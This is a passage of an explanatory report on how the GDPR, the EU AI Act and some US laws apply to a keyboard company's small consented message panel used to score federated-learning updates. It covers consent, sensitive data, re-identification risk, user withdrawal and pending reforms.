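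| Copying messages from phones | Allowed | Needs consent anyway |
| Messages that reveal health, religion or politics | Allowed with explicit consent | Not enough |
| A user who changes their mind | The company must stop | The company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue |
| Who ends up in the sample | Volunteers | Everyone who does not object |

The last row is an advantage of legitimate interests, because few people object. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), however, the company has to choose its legal basis before collecting the data and may not fall back on legitimate interests if the consent turns out to be defective.

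A trust score attached to a phone is also information about its owner, who never joined the panel. Legitimate interests are a better legal basis than consent for scoring these phones, since the score serves security and reveals little about what the owner typed.

### What the request has to say

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A switch that is on by default fails the last condition, so the default that gHacks described for Gboard's snippet sharing would not count as valid consent.

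The consent request must also state precisely what the data will be used for. The EDPB gives "IT-security purposes" as an example that is usually too vague without more detail. The keyboard company could write that it will store one message for up to 18 months, that two named teams may read it, and that software will use it to set how much weight other phones get in training the keyboard's model. The company must also identify itself, explain how to withdraw consent, and mention any risky transfer of the data abroad. If an outside auditor will hold the messages and rely on the same consent for its own purposes, as could happen under the *FL-OA* proposal, the request must name the auditor too.

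How much the company must disclose depends on the algorithm. FLTrust uses the reference update only to score clients, whereas BR-DRAG mixes it into the model. Consent to scoring does not cover training, so a company that switches from FLTrust to BR-DRAG should ask users for consent again. Similarly, the EDPB says a television network that collects viewing habits to recommend films needs new consent to use them for advertising.

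The company must ask for consent to each purpose separately, so that a user can accept scoring but refuse to let the company use the message for product research. The keyboard must work as before for a user who refuses everything. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) describes an app that loses functions when a user withdraws access to a motion sensor the app does not need. The loss of functions means that the consent was never valid, and the app's maker has to delete all the movement data it collected that way.

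### Employees, payment and children

Employees are the easiest contributors to vet, but it is hardest to get valid consent from them. The European Data Protection Board considers it unlikely that people can refuse their employer without fear of consequences, and accepts employees' consent only in exceptional cases where refusing has no adverse effect. It gives the example of a film crew working in an office, where staff who don't want to be filmed get equivalent desks elsewhere.

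It is harder to ask employees for private messages without harming them, particularly if a manager can see who refused. The company could instead assign employees to write invented messages during working hours, which would avoid asking about their private lives. It would probably rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, subject to national employment law. However, invented messages may be a poor guide to how clients write.

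The company can pay volunteers, because the EDPB does not rule out all incentives. It has to show that people were still free to refuse, and it must not penalize them for withdrawing. If it pays €5 per message and each user gives one message, it should let people keep the €5 when they withdraw. A few will take the payment and leave the next day, but with 300 users the company can lose at most €1,500. Offering a large sum to people who badly need it would be harder to defend.

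For online services offered directly to children, Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at which they can consent to data processing at 16, though countries may lower it to 13. Below that age, a parent has to agree, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify that they did. Most companies would rather recruit only adults for the panel, but teenagers' phones would still take part in training, and the server would evaluate their updates using adults' messages.

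### Health, voices and other people's words

Article 9 gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and a few other matters. The company can process such data only under one of the exceptions in that article, and explicit consent is the realistic one for this panel. The EDPB suggests confirming consent in two stages, for example by having the user reply "I agree" and then click a verification link.

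The company should ask everyone for explicit consent, because it cannot know in advance which messages are sensitive. If 1% of messages reveal something about health, a sample of 300 messages has a 95% chance of including at least one. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9 applies to the whole set if even one item is sensitive.

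A voice recording is biometric data in this sense only when the company processes it to identify the speaker. A company that collects dictation clips without account names might want to compare voices to check that 300 clips come from 300 people. That check would create biometric data, so the donors would have to agree to it explicitly.

Users can't consent for other people they mention, such as Anna in the message "Anna is having chemotherapy on Monday". The company might rely on legitimate interests to use a harmless remark about Anna, but to use information about her cancer treatment it would need her explicit consent or another exception in Article 9. Asking for her consent would mean telling her that a friend had shared the message.

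A practical safeguard is for the phone to replace real names with fake ones before a message leaves it, which the EDPB lists among the measures that can reduce harm from training data. If "Anna is having chemotherapy on Monday" becomes "Maria is having chemotherapy on Monday", a next-word model learns almost the same thing. The edited message may still not be anonymous if the company knows who sent it and the sender has only one friend with cancer. The phone could show users the edited message and let them choose a different one, but they might then withhold the kind of text the sample needs.

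### Google's voice reviewers in 2019

In the best-known European case of people listening to users' recordings, the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported in July 2019 that contractors were transcribing clips from Google Assistant. Its journalists listened to more than a thousand clips, and 153 came from devices that had started recording without being given the command. Some contained private conversations.

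On August 1 the data protection commissioner in Hamburg, where Google has its German headquarters, announced proceedings to stop the review. The commissioner used Article 66, which lets a national authority act alone for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection. Google told the authority that it would suspend human transcription across the EU for at least three months. In September Google said it would ask users to confirm their audio settings again before including their recordings in human review.

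About 15% of the clips that VRT NWS heard were recorded by accident, and people who had never used the assistant could be heard in any of them. A dictation company can avoid most of these problems by letting donors play a clip before they send it. It should also say in the request itself, not only in a privacy policy, that people may listen to the clips. The keyboard company should likewise warn its users that people may read the text they send.

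### How much to keep, for how long, and how safely

Under Article 5(1)(c), the company may collect only what it needs. This principle does not settle whether it should involve fewer people or take less from each. With the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, 300 people who give one message each provide 300 effective examples. A hundred people would have to give four messages each to provide about as many. With the larger panel, the company holds 100 fewer messages and learns less about each person, so that panel is easier to justify even though it costs more to recruit.

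The GDPR sets no fixed storage period. The company may keep the messages for as long as it needs them for scoring. If it regularly trains new models, it could defend keeping them for 18 months, which is Google's limit for donated speech. A company that trains one model in three weeks would have trouble explaining why it still has the messages two years later.

If the company stores the messages without any link to their senders, as Google does with donated clips, it cannot find a particular person's messages to delete them. Under Article 11, a company need not keep identities solely to comply with the GDPR. It is less clear that this excuses a company that promised users they could withdraw their consent and then built a system that could not delete their data on request. Giving each message a random label, and keeping a copy of the label on the user's phone, would solve the problem.

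Article 32 requires security that suits the risk. For this panel, that would include encryption, access limited to a few employees, and a log of who has read what. If the messages leak, the company generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, and it must tell the users if the risk to them is high. The company would also need a new panel, since attackers might now know the examples.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk. The regulators' 2017 guidelines list nine warning signs and advise an assessment in most cases where two are present. Private messages count as highly personal data, which is one sign, and scoring federated updates is arguably an innovative use of technology, which is another. Having employees or children on the panel would add a third. Three hundred messages are too few to count as large-scale processing, one of the usual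 triggers, but the company should still do the assessment because of the other signs. For a system this small, it can be short.

### Picking out one person among 300

A small panel exposes few people, but each is easier to single out. To check that its sample is balanced, the company might record each user's gender, one of five age bands and one of 16 regions, which makes 160 combinations. If all are equally common, about 46 of the 300 users will be the only person in the panel with their combination. In a panel of 3,000, there would almost certainly be no such users. The company can reduce this risk by deleting the details once it has used them to fill its quotas.

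Being part of a small sample gives panel members only limited protection against re-identification. An outsider who finds a match cannot be sure that it is the right person, because someone who is unique in the panel may not be unique in the country. However, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the Success of Re-identifications in Incomplete Datasets Using Generative Models*, estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, including a small sample.

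Deleting the name from a message does not make it anonymous, because its style and content can still reveal who wrote it, especially to an attacker who already knows the writer. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues tried to match anonymous blog posts to their authors among 100,000 blogs, using writing style alone. Their first guess was right more than 20% of the time. A single short message reveals much less about style, but its content may identify the writer. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had language models guess attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time.

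In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's data tries to find out whether it was in the sample. This may be harmless if the panel consists of keyboard users, but if it consists of a hospital's HIV patients, membership reveals the diagnosis.

Such attacks work better on models trained on less data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues attacked image classifiers trained on parts of CIFAR-10. When the attack flagged an image as training data, it was typically right 78% of the time for models trained on 2,500 images and 71% for models trained on 15,000, compared with 50% for random guessing.

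A root dataset leaks less through the finished model, at least in FLTrust, because the model never trains on it directly. The main risk comes from the reference update. Suppose an attacker has a message, the current model, the reference update, and a good estimate of the true direction. The attacker can then compare the noise in the message's gradient with the noise in the reference update. The expected cosine similarity between the two is about 1/√n if the message is one of the n in the sample, and zero otherwise.

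With 300 messages, the expected similarity is 0.058, barely above the random error of 0.05 assumed earlier, so one round reveals little. Over 100 rounds, if the errors are independent, the error of the average falls to 0.005 and membership becomes obvious. With 30,000 messages, the expected similarity would be 0.006, and even 100 rounds would leave the attacker unsure. A company with a small panel should therefore keep its reference updates secret and delete each one after use.

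The panel still compares favorably with other designs. DiverseFL would require every phone to share some sentences, and a flaw in the enclave could expose all of them. A leak from the panel would expose only the 300 users and the people they mention.

But protecting the panel also harms some clients. If the company discards every message about illness, phones whose owners write about cancer will tend to get lower scores, and the keyboard will work less well for those owners. Replacing names does less damage than deleting messages, which is a reason to prefer it wherever it gives enough protection.

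### One user withdraws

Six months after joining, one user opens the settings and taps "remove my message". Article 7(3) requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting, so if one tap was enough to join, the company can't require a phone call to leave. It then has to do the following:

1. Stop using the message and delete it, including copies in backups, in the set used for monitoring, and in the files of anyone hired to check it.
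2. Delete stored reference updates that included it and compute the next one from the remaining 299 messages.
3. Keep enough of a record to prove that the user had consented, but only for as long as a legal duty or possible claim requires.

An enclave makes the first step less certain. Wu and colleagues showed that an operator can restart an enclave from an earlier saved state, and an operator who does this can also bring back a message the enclave had deleted.

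When one of the 300 users withdraws, the scores hardly change. With the noise-to-signal ratio of 400 assumed earlier, removing that user's message rotates the reference update by about 2.5°. An honest client's expected score is about 0.50, and a typical score moves by only 0.002. Losing one ordinary user therefore doesn't threaten the defense, though losing the only speaker of a dialect would matter more.

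By the time a user withdraws consent, the model has learned from thousands of rounds of scores that depended on that user's message. According to the EDPB, processing that was lawful before the withdrawal remains lawful. The company does not have to undo those rounds merely because the user has left.

The company would have to act if the model still contained personal data about the user, because keeping the model would mean continuing to process that data. The EDPB accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting someone's data from it, directly or through queries, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. The company needs evidence of this that it can show a regulator.

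Under FLTrust, the company should be able to show easily that a withdrawn user's message can't be recovered from the model. The message only shifted the relative weights of other people's updates, by amounts too small to reconstruct a sentence from. With BR-DRAG, the same 300 messages shape the model directly, round after round. A language model could memorize some of them, so the company would have to test for that and might have to retrain. The choice of method affects both how easily users can withdraw and how accurate the model is.

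Recalculating the past training rounds exactly, without the message, would be worse for privacy than leaving them unchanged. The company would need to have stored every client's update. For a training run with 32.5 million updates of 1.4 million parameters each, that is about 180 terabytes of data that can leak information about every phone's owner. The result would still be wrong, because after the first changed round the phones would have received a different model and sent different updates. Only training again from the beginning would remove the message's influence completely.

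### When the consent was never valid

The position changes if the company never had a right to the messages. For example, if 30 of the 300 contributors were employees and a regulator decides that they could not freely refuse, the processing of their messages was unlawful from the start.

According to the EDPB, a regulator in such cases may impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is not possible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model. The measure must be proportionate, and the regulator can consider the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, the risk to the people concerned, and whether retraining would be feasible.

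The keyboard company can clearly erase the 30 messages, which would lower the expected cosine similarity between the reference and the true direction only from 0.65 to 0.63. If the company can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect its use. An order to delete a keyboard model used by millions because of 30 messages would then be hard to justify. If the model retains personal data, its continued use is open to challenge, and another company that licenses it has to check where the data came from.

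National law can be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision under which nobody may use data processed in violation of data protection rules.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

A bill in the EU's "Digital Omnibus" package would amend the GDPR, but as of December 2026 it is still a proposal, so the rules described so far remain in force.

The European Commission presented the bill in November 2025. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that a new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. Another change would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data in AI.

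Member states at first resisted Article 88c. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported a draft that explicitly opposed it, but the position that member states agreed in October includes a version of the article. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the text keeps the current definition of personal data, clarifies the legal basis for AI training data, and provides safeguards for using sensitive data in training.

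noyb's *AI* (2026) gives a much harsher reading. The privacy campaign group argues that companies could assume an overriding legitimate interest whenever they process data "in the context of AI", and that the safeguards in the article only repeat duties that already exist.

The European Parliament must agree its own position before it can negotiate with the member states. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In early December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within the EPP, its largest group.

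If the member states' version became law, the keyboard company would have a stronger case under Article 6 for using messages without consent. It would probably still need consent to copy them from phones. The new exceptions that White describes cover providing a service, measuring an audience, and protecting the user's device, whereas scoring updates protects the company's model.

### The AI Act's demand for representative data

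Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also document where the data came from and examine it for bias.

These duties do not apply yet. Another part of the Digital Omnibus, already law, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced that Parliament had approved this part in June.

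Hospitals that jointly train a diagnostic tool may be building a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, whereas an ordinary keyboard is not one. Article 10 of the Act doesn't mention data that a server uses to score updates. Since such data affects what the model learns, the hospitals would be wise to assume that it counts as training or validation data. They would then have to show that patients who consented resemble those who didn't, at least in ways that matter for the diagnosis. Article 10 makes no exception for a sample that is unrepresentative because many people exercised their right to refuse.

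### A contrast with the United States

In the United States, legal protection depends more on who holds the data. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it would normally apply to a hospital's root dataset but not to a message about chemotherapy that a user gives to a keyboard company. Some states protect data that HIPAA does not. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent for many uses of health data by companies outside HIPAA. In Illinois, a company needs a written release before it collects a voiceprint, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. A company that made voiceprints of 300 donors without a release could owe between $300,000 and $1.5 million, but recording their voices without making voiceprints would not trigger the law.
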